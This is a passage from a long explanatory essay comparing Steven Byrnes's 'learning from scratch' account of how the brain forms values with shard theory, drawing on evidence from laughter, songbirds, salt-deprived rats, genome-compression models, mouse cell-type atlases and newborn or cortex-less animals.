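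Genes therefore only have to connect the Assessor's output and its teaching signal to the right part of the Steering Subsystem.

According to Asterisk, Byrnes expects the brain to have hundreds to thousands of Assessors, mainly in the extended striatum. One predicts valence, roughly how much a thought attracts or repels the animal. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), Byrnes guesses that the valence predictor takes up about 20% of the extended striatum in rodents. Hundreds of others make what he calls visceral predictions, about bodily reactions such as salivation, and each takes up only a tiny fraction of a percent.

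An Assessor that looks only a fraction of a second ahead would be of little use for planning. In *The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning*, Byrnes proposes that a loop can let it predict further ahead, for instance that a meal will come within the next ten minutes. The Steering Subsystem sometimes overrides the prediction with its own signal. Otherwise it uses the prediction as the signal, and the Assessor learns to match its own later output. As in TD learning, this carries predictions back to earlier and earlier events. It also lets a thought trigger a reaction merely because similar thoughts did before.

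### Laughter

Byrnes gives his most detailed example in *A Theory of Laughter*, which he revised in December 2024. He proposes that the hypothalamus or brainstem has an innate rule that makes a person laugh, and feel more energetic and less worried, when there is some evidence of danger and, at the same time, stronger evidence of safety. He accepts the common view that laughter evolved as a signal of play, like the bow a dog makes to invite another dog to a chase. Young animals practise fighting and fleeing through play, and the signal helps prevent a real fight. Rats chirp at 50 kHz, too high for people to hear, when researchers tickle them.

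Tickling meets both conditions of the rule. An unexpected touch on a vulnerable spot such as the neck startles the person, while the company of friends is evidence of safety. People can't tickle themselves for the same reason that their own voices don't startle them. If the tickling becomes too intense, the evidence of danger outweighs the evidence of safety and it stops being fun.

Tickling and peekaboo can make a baby laugh before it understands much. Each laugh trains the Assessor that predicts laughter. Asterisk suggests that as the child's world model grows, the Assessor can learn to respond to more abstract situations, such as social threat or confusion. Laughing may also teach the cortex to mark certain situations as playful or friendly. In this way, a reflex from play-fighting could contribute to a taste for comedy or to affection for the people one laughs with.

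An adult can even laugh at a joke that the hypothalamus cannot understand. In one that Byrnes discusses, a hunter phones the emergency services because his friend seems to be dead. The operator tells him to make sure, and the hunter fires a shot. The listener switches between two readings of "make sure", and Byrnes thinks one triggers danger signals and the other safety signals. Thoughts can change several times a second, but arousal takes perhaps a second or two to fade, so the signals overlap and satisfy the rule.

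Robert Provine studied people talking in public places and found that only 10% to 20% of the comments just before a laugh were even remotely humorous. A typical comment before a laugh was "I'll see you guys later!" Byrnes explains laughter after unfunny comments by mild embarrassment, surprise and similar feelings in otherwise safe company. That is plausible, but "danger" and "safety" are loose enough to fit almost any conversation, and he expects readers to accuse him of special pleading. His rule does predict that laughter first increases and then decreases as the evidence of danger grows. He has not found the neurons that implement the rule. One cluster in the hypothalamus looked promising because destroying it reduced laughter in rodents more than tenfold, but Byrnes thinks it is more likely to control defensive behaviour.

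### From moving objects to hands and gaze

A 2012 computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman demonstrates more clearly that a crude innate signal can teach a complex concept. As Asterisk describes it, the model starts with a simple visual cue for events in which one object makes another move. Whatever caused the movement is probably a hand, so the model labels it as one and learns what hands look like. It also has an innate face detector, which directs it to the eyes. It learns to tell which way someone is looking by assuming that people tend to look towards hands. An infant could in turn use gaze to learn to attend to what its carer is attending to, which helps with imitation and with understanding other minds.

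No one specifies in advance which of the system's units will represent a hand, so for this one concept the model provides an answer to Turner's question of how genes could reach something learned. The teaching signal is not a reward, which fits Byrnes's many specialized signals better than shard theory's emphasis on reward. But the model only learns to recognize hands and gaze, and caring about them would require a further step. A computer can learn this way, but that doesn't establish that infants do.

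### Birds that correct their own songs

Songbirds provide evidence from real brains. A young male zebra finch memorizes an adult tutor's song, then practises alone until he can reproduce it, without anyone rewarding him for good notes. *Correctness is its own reward* (2025) therefore argues that such a learner must construct an internal reward function, a representation of good performance against which it can judge its attempts. Dopamine neurons seem to signal how well each attempt matches. Asterisk reports that they respond according to whether a note came out closer to the tutor's song or further from it. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals, and the song does not change.

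Researchers broadly agree that dopamine matters here. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Neural mechanism of dopamine modulating singing related behavior in songbirds*, give it a key role in learning and maintaining song. But it may do more than signal errors. *Dopamine Depletion Affects Vocal Acoustics and Disrupts Sensorimotor Adaptation in Songbirds* (2019), a study of Bengalese finches, concludes that dopamine may also affect the bird's effort and its choice of correction.

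The finches compare their singing with a song they have learned, whereas the hypothetical bird in Byrnes's essay has a brainstem that could judge a song without a tutor. The finches' comparison is a problem for any theory in which reward comes only from fixed sensory triggers like sugar, because no sense organ can detect a match with a remembered song. Asterisk counts the finding in Byrnes's favour and suggests that the bird builds something like a Thought Assessor for the match. That interpretation is less certain than the finding, since a Thought Assessor predicts an innate reaction and it is unclear which one a well-copied note would predict. Shard theory is also compatible with the result, because the theory doesn't depend on how the brain calculates reward.

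Byrnes's account also requires a brain that can train many predictors separately, and the anatomy of the fruit fly brain supports this. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, and each kind sends signals to its own compartments of the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learning associations.

### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

An experiment by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge (2013) distinguishes the two accounts more clearly. From time to time, a small stick came out of the wall of a rat's cage and a sound played. After eight seconds the stick withdrew, and a device sprayed extremely salty water into the rat's mouth. The rats soon disliked the stick, and one stayed pressed against the opposite wall. The researchers then injected the rats with two chemicals that produce the sensation of severe salt deprivation. When the stick next appeared, without any salt water, the rats went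 straight to it, jumped on it and gnawed it.

The rats had never been short of salt before. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009) explains that salt is so useful for such tests because laboratory animals eat plenty of it, which lets researchers create an appetite the animals have never had. The rats had learned only bad things about the stick. Ordinary TD learning would have left it with a negative value until they tasted salt in the new state and found it pleasant. A shard built up by rewards and punishments should likewise have kept them away from the stick.

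Byrnes argues that the rats' prediction stayed the same but their response to it changed. In both states, the stick led their Assessors to predict the taste of salt. The Steering Subsystem has an innate rule that salt is good when the body lacks it, so after the injection it assigned positive valence to the same prediction. In the 2009 model, the body's current state can immediately change a cue's learned value. Byrnes adds an account of which part of the brain makes the change.

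An older series of experiments by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine seems to contradict this. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When the researchers later tested them while they were thirsty, with the lever and chain disconnected, only those that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty favoured the lever. The rats apparently had to learn from experience that a drink is especially good when they are thirsty, as shard theory would suggest.

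Byrnes attributes the difference between the two results to timing. He thinks visceral predictions fade within seconds if there is a delay or distraction before the outcome, whereas predictions of valence last much longer. For example, someone may spell-check a job application because a job would improve their chances with a person they love, but the spell-checking won't make their heart race. In the salt experiment, the spray followed the stick immediately, while the rats in the lever experiment had to walk to a container and open a flap before they could drink. Balleine had noticed in 1992 that flap opening, unlike lever pressing, changed with hunger even in rats without relevant experience. This could have been because the flap smelled of food, but a more systematic study in 1995 found that experience mattered only slightly for almost immediate outcomes and more for distant ones.

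Byrnes knew these results when he worked out his explanation, so they don't test it independently. Still, the salt experiment is the best evidence for his account over shard theory, at least for bodily needs. It is weaker evidence for learning from scratch, because an evolutionary psychologist could argue that an innate mechanism for managing the diet would also connect a learned cue to a bodily need.

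### Where the two accounts disagree

Pope and Turner expect a much simpler reward function than Byrnes does. In the discussion under their essay, one of them endorsed a reader's summary of their view, which says that human values come from a general learning algorithm and a number of evolutionary nudges, which have hardly had to change since humans and chimpanzees diverged. Byrnes believes that the hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds to low thousands of groups of neurons, each with its own function. He thinks a squirrel's cortex learns to bury nuts and a human's learns to seek status mainly because the two receive different rewards. Research on mice gives his view some support. Asterisk cites one circuit in the hypothalamus that makes isolation unpleasant and drives the animal to seek company, and another that controls mating.

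The two accounts also disagree about the role of reward in adults. In shard theory, reward matters mainly because of what it has already strengthened. Once shards can plan, they may steer a person away from a reward, as when someone refuses a drug for fear of becoming addicted. In Byrnes's account, the Steering Subsystem responds to every thought throughout life. The difference is smaller in practice, because the Steering Subsystem often just accepts the learned prediction of valence. But it can also overrule the prediction, and the behavior of salt-deprived rats suggests that it sometimes does.

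Part of the disagreement is about the word "value". In reinforcement learning, value is the future reward an agent can expect. Pope and Turner use the word for an influence on decisions, so a person has as many values as shards. Byrnes distinguishes innate drives from explicit goals, such as wanting to get out of debt, which arise when innate drives interact with learned concepts. He thinks the brain must combine all considerations into a single valence, since a person can't both stay on the couch and go to the gym. Pope and Turner would therefore describe the child's love of juice as a shard, while Byrnes would describe it as a thought with positive valence. The two descriptions make different predictions only when the body's state changes or an innate reaction intervenes.

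### Values as linguistic concepts

Beren Millidge, a researcher in AI and neuroscience, draws on both accounts but gives language a larger role. He argues that human values are primarily concepts that people learn from the speech and writing around them, much as a language model does. The learned world model places related concepts close together. A concept such as fairness gains positive valence partly because people constantly mention it alongside words like "right" and "good", and partly because they praise those who act on it.

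In Millidge's view, basic rewards like food and warmth dominate behaviour only while they are scarce. A comfortable person gets little guidance from them and falls back on ideas of what one should do, which come mainly from culture. Valence also spreads between neighbouring concepts. If people often hear two political positions together and already like one, they tend to start liking the other, even if the two are logically unrelated. Millidge calls his proposal speculative, but unlike the juice example, it explains why values differ between cultures and why a conversation can change them.

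Language can't be the whole explanation, since rats and finches pursue goals without it. Byrnes also points to high-functioning sociopaths, writing in *Two subsystems* that he has known a couple of them well and that they understood the world, themselves and language but seemed to lack some of the usual social instincts. If they had learned the concept of kindness as well as anyone else, the concept alone was not enough to make them care. A couple of acquaintances are weak evidence, but Millidge still has to explain where words like "good" get their own valence, and he agrees that innate rewards contribute to it.

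### Sympathy and approval

In essays from 2024 and 2025, Byrnes tries to specify the innate rewards behind social values. One, sympathy reward, makes another person's happiness pleasant to think about and their suffering unpleasant. He uses it to explain compassion. Another, approval reward, makes it pleasant to believe that someone else thinks well of you, and he uses it to explain why people seek status and enforce norms. Both depend on Thought Assessors, which first learn from encounters with real people and can later respond to imagined people.

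This offers an answer to the problem of the rude text message. As the woman rereads her words, she imagines her friend's annoyance. Assessors trained on real faces and voices predict the reaction that a real frown would have caused, and the Steering Subsystem turns that prediction into embarrassment. Pope and Turner could add such a circuit to shard theory, but they would have to accept a more complicated reward function. The circuit is still hypothetical, and Byrnes writes in *A Theory of Laughter* that he is not completely sure humans have an innate drive for status.

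## Theoretical evidence: genome size, cortical uniformity and cell types

Both accounts of how values form assume that the cortex starts without useful content. A common argument for this is that the human genome is far too small to describe a brain.

### How much a genome can hold

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each has one of four possible values and so carries 2 bits, for a total of 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes. A complete list of the brain's wiring would have to include the target of every synapse. Picking one neuron out of 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so listing the targets of 100 trillion synapses would take about 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits, not counting the synapses' strengths. That is nearly 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

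Neurons connect mostly to their neighbours, which shortens the list of connections, but not enough for it to fit in the genome. If each synapse had only 10,000 possible targets, specifying one would take about 13 bits, and the list would still be some 200,000 times too long.

A small animal's genome can be large enough to specify every connection between its neurons. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table of every possible connection needs only about 90,000 entries, and the worm's genome holds about 200 million bits. Worms of the same inbred strain have largely the same wiring.

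In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes applies the argument to the cerebellum. The adult cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, more than half the neurons in the brain, and he finds it hard to imagine that less than a gigabyte of DNA determines exactly what each one connects to.

This calculation rules out a genome that specifies every synapse individually, but a genome can also contain rules. A short rule such as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" can wire a grid of any size. Growing nerve fibres can also find matching partners using molecules on the surfaces of cells. With such rules, a few genes can determine billions of connections, though not each one independently. A simple grid is of little use to an animal, however, and it is harder to establish whether short rules can build a circuit that recognizes something or controls a body before any learning.

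### Zador's case for innate wiring

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, argues in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and not from clever learning algorithms. He calls the mismatch between genome and brain the genomic bottleneck, because evolved information about wiring must fit in the genome to reach the next generation.

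Zador's main evidence is how soon after birth or hatching animals can function. One artificial system for answering questions about pictures needed more than 10 million labelled examples. A child who asked a question every second, day and night, would take about four months to collect as many. Zador accepts that learning without labels could use much more data, but he doubts that even an excellent method would be fast enough. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders hatch ready to hunt. Related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents.

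Zador also argues that natural selection favors innate abilities. Suppose one species performs at 98% of its adult level at birth, while a competitor starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up. If they are otherwise equal, the first will outcompete the second, because more of its young survive and it breeds sooner. Learning is an advantage when the surroundings change too quickly for evolution to keep up. A fruit-eating animal might have an innate tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

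Byrnes can accept most of this, because Zador discusses the brain as a whole. If the brainstem and hypothalamus control the colt's first steps and the mouse's digging, neither behavior is evidence about the cortex. One of Zador's examples does involve a region that Byrnes thinks learns from scratch, the hippocampus. In rats, it contains place cells, which fire when the animal is at a particular spot, and a map of such cells appears the first time a pup explores an open space outside the nest. Zador concludes that the tendency to form maps is innate and that each map is learned, and Byrnes's hypothesis allows for both.

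### Compressing a network into a small genome

Zador and his colleagues later tested whether a small artificial genome could give a large network useful abilities at the start. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, used two networks. The large one performs a task and stands for the brain. The small one generates the large one's weights and stands for the genome. The method works as follows:

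1. Every neuron in the large network gets a label made of ones and zeros, which represent the presence or absence of molecules on its surface.
2. The large network starts with random weights and trains briefly on the task.
3. The small network trains to predict those weights. Its input is the labels of two neurons, and its output is the strength of the connection between them.
4. The small network's predictions become the large network's new starting weights.
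5. The cycle repeats, 500 times in the image tasks. The researchers then test the large network with the weights that the small network generates, before any further training.

The small network has far fewer parameters than the large one has weights, so it cannot store each weight individually and has to encode regularities among them. The compression ratio is the size of the large network divided by the size of the small one.

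| Task | Weights in the large network | Compression | Performance before further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing handwritten digits | 636,000 | 322-fold | 94% correct (chance 10%, fully trained 98%) |
| The same | 636,000 | 1,038-fold | 79% correct |
| Sorting photographs into ten kinds | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% correct (chance 10%, fully trained 89%) |
| Playing the video game BeamRider | 3.3 million | 492-fold | Almost as good as fully trained |
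| Making a simulated cheetah run | 6,092 | 4.9-fold | Close to fully trained |

In BeamRider, the starting performance remained excellent up to about 3,500-fold compression.

These results refute the simplest version of the genome-size argument. Even if each number in the genome for the 322-fold network took 32 bits, that genome would fit into about 8 kilobytes, and it would produce a network that recognizes digits without training. A genome of 775 megabytes has room for many such circuits. The results also bear on Turner's argument that genes cannot locate learned concepts. In this model, the neuron that responds to the digit 7 has a fixed label, so a genome could connect another circuit to it in advance. This would help only with things that stayed the same for many generations, such as faces or snakes, and not with money or marriage.

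One control experiment separates two ways a genome might help. Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the generated weights, which kept the same mixture of strong and weak connections but put them in the wrong places. The network then started at chance but learned much faster than usual, so it was learning from scratch in Byrnes's sense, with an innate advantage. The unshuffled network was not learning from scratch, because it was useful before it had learned anything.

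It is unclear whether real genomes do this. The researchers say they did not intend a realistic model of development or evolution. In their method, what a network learns in one generation changes the genome of the next. Lamarck thought inheritance worked this way, but it does not. Their compression ratios are also far below the several hundred thousand that a human brain would require. They point out that the smallest possible genome grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, so larger brains should allow higher ratios, but nobody has shown that a network anywhere near the size of a human brain would still perform well.

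### Random wiring that works at birth

Zador's laboratory has also built a version in which chance affects every connection, described by Lachi, Huang and colleagues in *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability*. The model sorts neurons into types. For each pair of types, the genome stores only the average connection strength and how much the strengths vary around it. Each brain is a random draw from these distributions, so two animals with the same genome have different wiring.

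The random method did worse than the older, deterministic one at low compression but better at high compression, on both digits and photographs. In the simulated cheetah and a four-legged "ant", performance before learning fell gradually as the researchers reduced the number of cell types, then dropped sharply below about 16. Networks from one genome also differed in ability. When the researchers put a hundred of them in control of a simulated robot, some were good on rough ground and others on stairs.

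Byrnes argues that if the connections within a small cluster of cells are random, the animal cannot use the output until it learns how. But the model shows that random local wiring and innate ability can coexist if the averages differ between cell types. With only one type, the model amounts to ordinary random initialization, and Byrnes's conclusion follows. His argument is therefore strongest where huge numbers of similar cells mix their inputs at random, as he thinks granule cells do. Elsewhere, local randomness would not be enough to show that a region starts out useless.

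### The genome as a generative model

Real embryos are very different from engineers' networks. In *The Genomic Code*, Mitchell and Cheney (2024) discuss how to describe the genome's role in an embryo's development. They reject the common comparison to a blueprint. Each part of a blueprint corresponds to a part of the building, whereas no stretch of DNA corresponds to a particular part of the body, and a blueprint doesn't explain how to build anything. They also object to "program", which wrongly suggests an explicit list of steps. They prefer "recipe", because a recipe relies on physics and chemistry for much of the result and no two cakes come out the same, but they find it too vague to turn into a mathematical model.

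Mitchell and Cheney's own comparison is with an autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures, say of horses, into a few numbers in a narrow middle layer and is trained to reconstruct the pictures from them. Those numbers have to capture what horses have in common. The second half of the network, the decoder, can then turn similar numbers into pictures of new horses. In a *variational* autoencoder, the middle layer holds ranges instead of exact values, so the horses vary. Mitchell and Cheney liken evolution to the first half of the network, the genome to the middle layer and the growing embryo to the decoder. Unlike the network, an embryo has to build its own decoder as it grows.

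On this view, genes influence the brain indirectly and in combination, so the absence of a gene for a given synapse or concept is weak evidence about what is innate. However, the comparison doesn't favour either side, because development could turn a compressed genome into a cortex full of ready-made circuits or one that is only ready to learn.

### One algorithm throughout the cortex

The adult neocortex handles vision, hearing, movement, language and planning. According to the cortical uniformity hypothesis, all its areas run more or less the same algorithm. Byrnes thinks that anyone who accepts this should probably accept learning from scratch too, because he sees no other way one algorithm could do so many jobs. A single learning algorithm can learn to do very different things if it receives different data and teaching signals. For example, engineers use the transformer, the network design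 behind today's language models, for text, images, music and robot control.

Byrnes's evidence for uniformity includes the boundary between older and newer kinds of cortex. The neocortex mostly has six layers and the older kinds have as few as three, but anatomists find a fairly continuous series of intermediate forms. Byrnes argues that this could not happen if the two kinds ran unrelated algorithms. A program that sorts lists cannot be changed gradually into one that solves logic puzzles while remaining useful at every step. But an engineer can shrink some parts of a learning network bit by bit until they vanish, and the network will still learn at every stage. Zador also mentions a long-standing idea that the neocortex consists of many copies of one basic circuit, and notes that the wiring of visual cortex closely resembles that of auditory cortex.

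Cortical uniformity has considerable exceptions. Parts of the primate visual cortex have more than six layers. Layer thickness and neuron shape vary from area to area, and one study that Byrnes cites distinguishes 180 areas in the human cortex. A commenter on his essay added that areas also develop differently, and suggested that only Jeff Hawkins believes in literal uniformity. Byrnes replied with a quotation in which Hawkins also accepts variations. Byrnes treats these as differences in settings and architecture, and predicts that a researcher who fully understood one area would be well on the way to understanding all the others.

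Even if he is right, a uniform cortex could still carry innate content. Two networks can share a layout and a learning rule while one has weights for recognizing faces and the other has weights for recognizing speech. Natural selection could in principle have supplied some of those weights. In adults, decades of learning have filled cortical areas with very different content, yet the areas still look alike to an anatomist. So the fact that areas of a newborn's cortex look alike can't show that they lack innate content.

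The inference from uniformity is weaker than Byrnes suggests, because "evolutionary pretraining", which gives the cortex some useful weights from the start, explains the same facts. Uniformity does count against the idea that each mental ability has its own specially designed machinery in the cortex (Cosmides and Tooby's cheat detector might be an example). It also raises a question for pretraining, because genes can give two areas different starting weights only by acting differently on their cells, and that requires something that distinguishes the cells.

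Byrnes says his confidence comes mostly from years of assuming both uniformity and learning from scratch while trying to explain facts about the brain and behaviour. He expected false assumptions to lead him quickly to a dead end, but he keeps finding explanations he considers elegant. This is a reasonable motive for pursuing the idea, but it is weak evidence for other people, because he chose the facts himself and several of his explanations, such as the one for laughter, are flexible enough to fit many observations.

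### Counting kinds of cells

Genes can treat neurons differently by making them into different types. In December 2023, two teams published atlases of the cell types in the adult mouse brain. Both measured which genes were active in millions of single cells or cell nuclei, then used a computer to group those with similar activity into clusters.

Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023), in *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, analysed 4.4 million nuclei from 92 locations. They kept splitting groups as long as at least three marker genes separated them, and ended up with 4,998 clusters, 97% of them neurons. The midbrain was the most diverse, followed by the hypothalamus and then the pons and medulla, the lower parts of the brainstem. Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023), in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, found 5,322 clusters and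 much the same pattern. The excitatory neurons of the entire cortex, in the broad sense, formed 517 clusters, while a group of mostly midbrain and hindbrain excitatory neurons formed 1,431, even though the cortex is 4 to 15 times larger than any of the other major structures.

Asterisk presents this as support for Byrnes. A learning system needs only a generic, somewhat random scaffold and a learning rule, whereas a system of innate drives and reflexes needs a lot of specific circuitry. If genes can use cell types like address labels to direct connections, the brainstem and hypothalamus have many more labels per unit of volume.

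The atlases do suggest that genes specify the Steering Subsystem in detail. They are much less informative about whether the cortex starts out useless, for several reasons:

- The hypothalamus and brainstem consist of many small nuclei, each with its own cells. Yao and colleagues found more clusters in single cortical areas than in many of these nuclei.
- Clusters in the hypothalamus and brainstem tend to resemble one another closely, while those in the cortex differ more. A count treats a slight difference and a large one alike.
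- The thalamus also has few types for its size, and Byrnes no longer includes it among the parts that learn from scratch. A low count is therefore not a reliable sign of a learning system.
- Both atlases describe adults. Genes that distinguish cells while the brain is being wired may be inactive later.
- Several hundred types may be plenty. Lachi and colleagues' simulated animals needed only about 16 for some innate control of their bodies, though those bodies were far simpler than a mouse's.

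The location of the cell types supports Byrnes's argument more than their number does. Clusters in the cortex spread over large distances, while those in the hypothalamus and brainstem are confined to small, well-defined places. We would expect this if the cortex repeated much the same set of parts throughout.

The atlas by Yao and colleagues also reveals a problem with Byrnes's boundary. They found that neurons in one part of the amygdala, which anatomists class with the striatum, closely resemble neurons at the front of the hypothalamus. Byrnes includes part of the amygdala in his extended striatum, though he already suspected that one piece of it belongs in the Steering Subsystem.

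### Why evolution might not set the weights in advance

The most direct theoretical objection to learning from scratch is that animals should benefit from being born with some of what they would otherwise have to learn. The commenter who had questioned cortical uniformity observed that the world has contained edges for as long as animals have had eyes. If evolution could build edge detectors into the visual cortex, it is unclear why every animal would have to learn them.

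Shuvaev and colleagues support this objection with a simple model of survival:

p(t + 1) = p(t) × [1 − a(1 − c(t))]

Here p(t) is the probability that an animal is still alive at time t, c(t) is how often it performs a task correctly, and a, which ranges from 0 to 1, is how much mistakes matter. If a is 0.1, an animal that is right 94% of the time has a 0.6% chance of dying at each step, and one that is right 10% of the time has a 9% chance. In their simulation, animals with innate ability completely replaced those that started from nothing within several dozen generations. The researchers acknowledge that the model doesn't explain why young mammals stay helpless for so long.

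Byrnes replied that he thinks parts of the cortex mix their inputs in a locally random way, for reasons related to how neurons learn, and that this would prevent evolution from setting the later connections usefully. He also denied that a head start requires preset weights, since a convolutional network starts with random weights and still has a useful inductive bias.

The commenter first said that learning from scratch was computationally intractable. After Byrnes pointed out that he had trained such a network on his laptop, the commenter withdrew this and said instead that an animal has too much to learn in too little time. The commenter was not persuaded about local randomness, arguing that neighbouring cells in the sensory areas respond to similar things, so even a random selection from a small group would pass on an orderly signal that evolution could use.

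Another answer to the objection is that selection acts on the whole animal. In the survival model, c(t) measures how well the animal does, whichever part of its brain is responsible. If the brainstem and a parent keep a young mouse alive while its cortex learns, a preset cortex improves its chances much less than it otherwise would. Preset weights may also bring smaller benefits than expected. In the photograph task, they gave the network a better start but did not make it learn faster after that. They can even do harm, as when a network with weights preset for handwritten digits learned to recognize clothes more slowly than one with random weights.

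Edges are a better candidate for presetting than most features because they are useful for almost any visual task. When Shuvaev and colleagues switched a network from photographs to house numbers, presetting the weights in its first two layers sped up learning, while presetting only the last two layers slowed it down. If the early visual cortex also starts with preset edge detectors, shard theory's version of the hypothesis is false there, though Byrnes's could still hold.

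## Behavioural evidence from newborn animals and animals without a cortex

If genes preset some of the cortex's connections, an animal might use them before it has learned anything, so newborns that can walk, peck or recognize a parent are an obvious place to look for evidence. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes asks three questions about any useful behaviour in a newborn: whether the experiment demonstrates it, whether the animal could have learned it already, and which part of the brain produces it.

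### Walking and pecking

Foals usually stand within an hour or two of birth, and wildebeest calves within minutes. Biologists call such animals precocial, and animals born helpless, like mice and humans, altricial. Part of the difference is that precocial animals are born at a later stage of development. Garwicz, Christensson and Psouni (2009) compared 24 mammal species and found that adult brain size predicted quite accurately when a species starts to walk, counting from conception instead of birth. A foal walks on its first day largely because its nervous system is more mature at birth than that of an altricial animal.

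A fetus moves its legs, so it may get some practice in the womb, though not at carrying its own weight. The evidence about which part of the brain produces walking is better. In 1966 Shik, Severin and Orlovsky cut through the brainstem of cats, which disconnected the cortex and striatum from the spinal cord. A weak electric current in the midbrain then made the cats walk on a treadmill, and a stronger one made them trot and gallop. The experiment shows that the cortex isn't needed to produce the steps. It doesn't show that walking is unlearned, because the cats were not newborns and still had a cerebellum.

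Pecking is harder to classify. Kuo watched chick embryos through windows in the shell. Within the first few days, the beating heart pushes the embryo's head up and down. Later the embryo nods by itself, opens its bill as it nods, and swallows the fluid that enters. Lehrman used Kuo's work to argue against Lorenz that the hatchling's peck develops out of these movements. Lorenz replied that a chick can't learn from its heartbeat where a grain of food is.

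Eckhard Hess (1956) tested chicks' aim by hatching them in the dark and fitting them with prisms that shifted everything they saw to one side. The chicks pecked to that side of the target. After a few days of practice, their pecks landed closer together but still to that side. Rossi (1968) later found that chicks can adapt to prisms to some extent, but this doesn't explain their aim on the first attempt. Neither experiment identified the brain region that guides the peck.

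Gilbert Gottlieb showed that researchers can easily overlook learning before hatching. Ducklings hatched in an incubator prefer a mother duck's call to a chicken's, although they have never heard either. But they have heard their own calls and their siblings', because ducklings start calling inside the egg. When Gottlieb silenced embryos and kept them isolated, they did not prefer the duck's call after hatching, so the preference depends on hearing those earlier calls.

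### Imprinting and the preference for hens

Visual preferences are harder to explain this way, since a chick that hatches in the dark has never seen anything. Mark Johnson and Gabriel Horn found that such chicks come to prefer a stuffed junglefowl, the wild ancestor of the domestic chicken, to a red box. The preference appears about a day after hatching if the chicks have had a chance to move about. It depends mainly on the stuffed bird's head and neck. A stuffed polecat attracts chicks about as well, so the preference isn't specific to hens.

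Chicks also have preferences about movement. Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005) showed newly hatched chicks points of light that moved like the joints of a walking hen. The chicks preferred these to points that moved randomly or as one rigid object, and they showed the same preference when the points moved like a walking cat. Lemaire, Rosa-Salva and colleagues (2022), from the same research group, showed chicks several moving discs. The chicks preferred displays in which the timing of one disc's movement did not reveal when the others would move. Spontaneous activity in the retina could conceivably prepare a chick for movement in general, but it is hard to see how it could prepare it to recognise the shape of a head.

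These crude preferences direct the chick towards something worth learning about. Horn and his colleagues traced imprinting memory to a small area of the chick's forebrain now called the intermediate medial mesopallium. This area is part of the pallium, or cortex in the broad sense. When Horn and McCabe (1984) destroyed it on both sides, chicks trained on a red box lost their preference for the box, while chicks trained on a stuffed junglefowl still approached the fowl. Chicks with this damage had trouble recognizing an individual hen, though they could still learn other tasks for a reward.

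This is what Byrnes would expect if the brainstem supplied the inborn preference and the pallium learned the details. Asterisk describes the superior colliculus as a mostly innate visual system that detects movement, faces and threats, and birds have a counterpart, the optic tectum. But the lesions show only that the inborn preference doesn't depend on one area of the pallium. Vallortigara's group has looked for neurons that become active when an inexperienced chick first sees another chick or lifelike movement. They found some in the hypothalamus, as Byrnes would predict, and others in the septum and part of the amygdala, where his boundary between innate circuits and those that learn from scratch is less certain. These neurons might detect the other chick themselves or only respond to a signal from the tectum.

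### Raising chicks and networks on the same images

The object-permanence experiment that Byrnes tried to explain came from a laboratory that controls everything a chick sees. In an earlier study, Justin Wood (2013) raised chicks in chambers where the only objects were virtual ones on screens. For the first week, each chick saw only one object, from a narrow range of angles. In the second week, one screen showed that object from a new angle and another showed a different object. Most chicks spent more time with the familiar object, so seeing a single object had been enough for them to learn to recognize it from new angles.

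The chicks did need the right kind of experience. Wood and Wood (2018) showed some chicks an object that moved smoothly and others the same views in a jumbled order. Only the first group learned to recognize the object from new angles. This would be expected if chicks learn by assuming that successive images show the same thing, whereas an innate ability to recognize objects should not depend on smooth movement.

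Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) tested whether an artificial network could learn as much as a chick from the same images. They simulated a chick's chamber in a video-game engine, recorded what a chick would see there, and trained vision transformers on the recordings. Vision transformers have less image-specific structure built in than convolutional networks do. The transformers started with random weights and learned to treat images close together in time as similar. After training, they could recognize the object from new angles, as the chicks could.

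In a harder test, chicks succeeded and artificial networks failed. Garimella, Pak and colleagues (2024) raised chicks with one object in front of one background, and the chicks later recognized the object against other backgrounds. The researchers also put several kinds of network into simulated chicks and raised them in a virtual copy of the chamber. None of the networks could recognize the object against other backgrounds, because they had learned the object and its background together. The chicks therefore have some advantage that these networks lacked. It could be preset knowledge of what an object is, but it could equally be a better learning rule or help from the brainstem, both of which Byrnes allows.

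### Life without a cortex

Removing the cortex tests more directly what it contributes. Murphy, MacLean and Hamilton (1981) destroyed the neocortex of hamsters at birth. The animals grew up almost normally and showed the usual behaviour of their species, including play and care of their young. Other hamsters, in which they also destroyed the cingulate cortex and the part of the hippocampus beneath it, never played and were poor mothers.

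Young rats without a cortex also play. Panksepp, Normansell and colleagues (1994) found that these rats invited play about as readily as other rats, though they pinned their partners less often. Pellis, Pellis and Whishaw (1992) found that such rats attack and defend themselves in play, but their tactics don't change with age the way normal rats' do.

Bjorn Merker reviewed research on animals without a cortex in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007). Rats that lose the cortex soon after birth can walk, climb, swim, groom, eat, fight and mate, and the females can raise pups, though less competently than intact rats. They are clumsy with their paws and do badly on tasks that rely heavily on memory.

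Merker also described children with hydranencephaly, a condition in which fluid replaces most of the cerebral hemispheres, usually after damage before birth. He spent a week with several affected families. The children were awake and alert, turned towards sounds, smiled and laughed, and cried or arched their backs when upset. They responded differently to familiar people and strangers, and had favourite tunes and toys. Some kicked at trinkets hanging within reach. They did not learn to talk, and they depended on others for almost everything.

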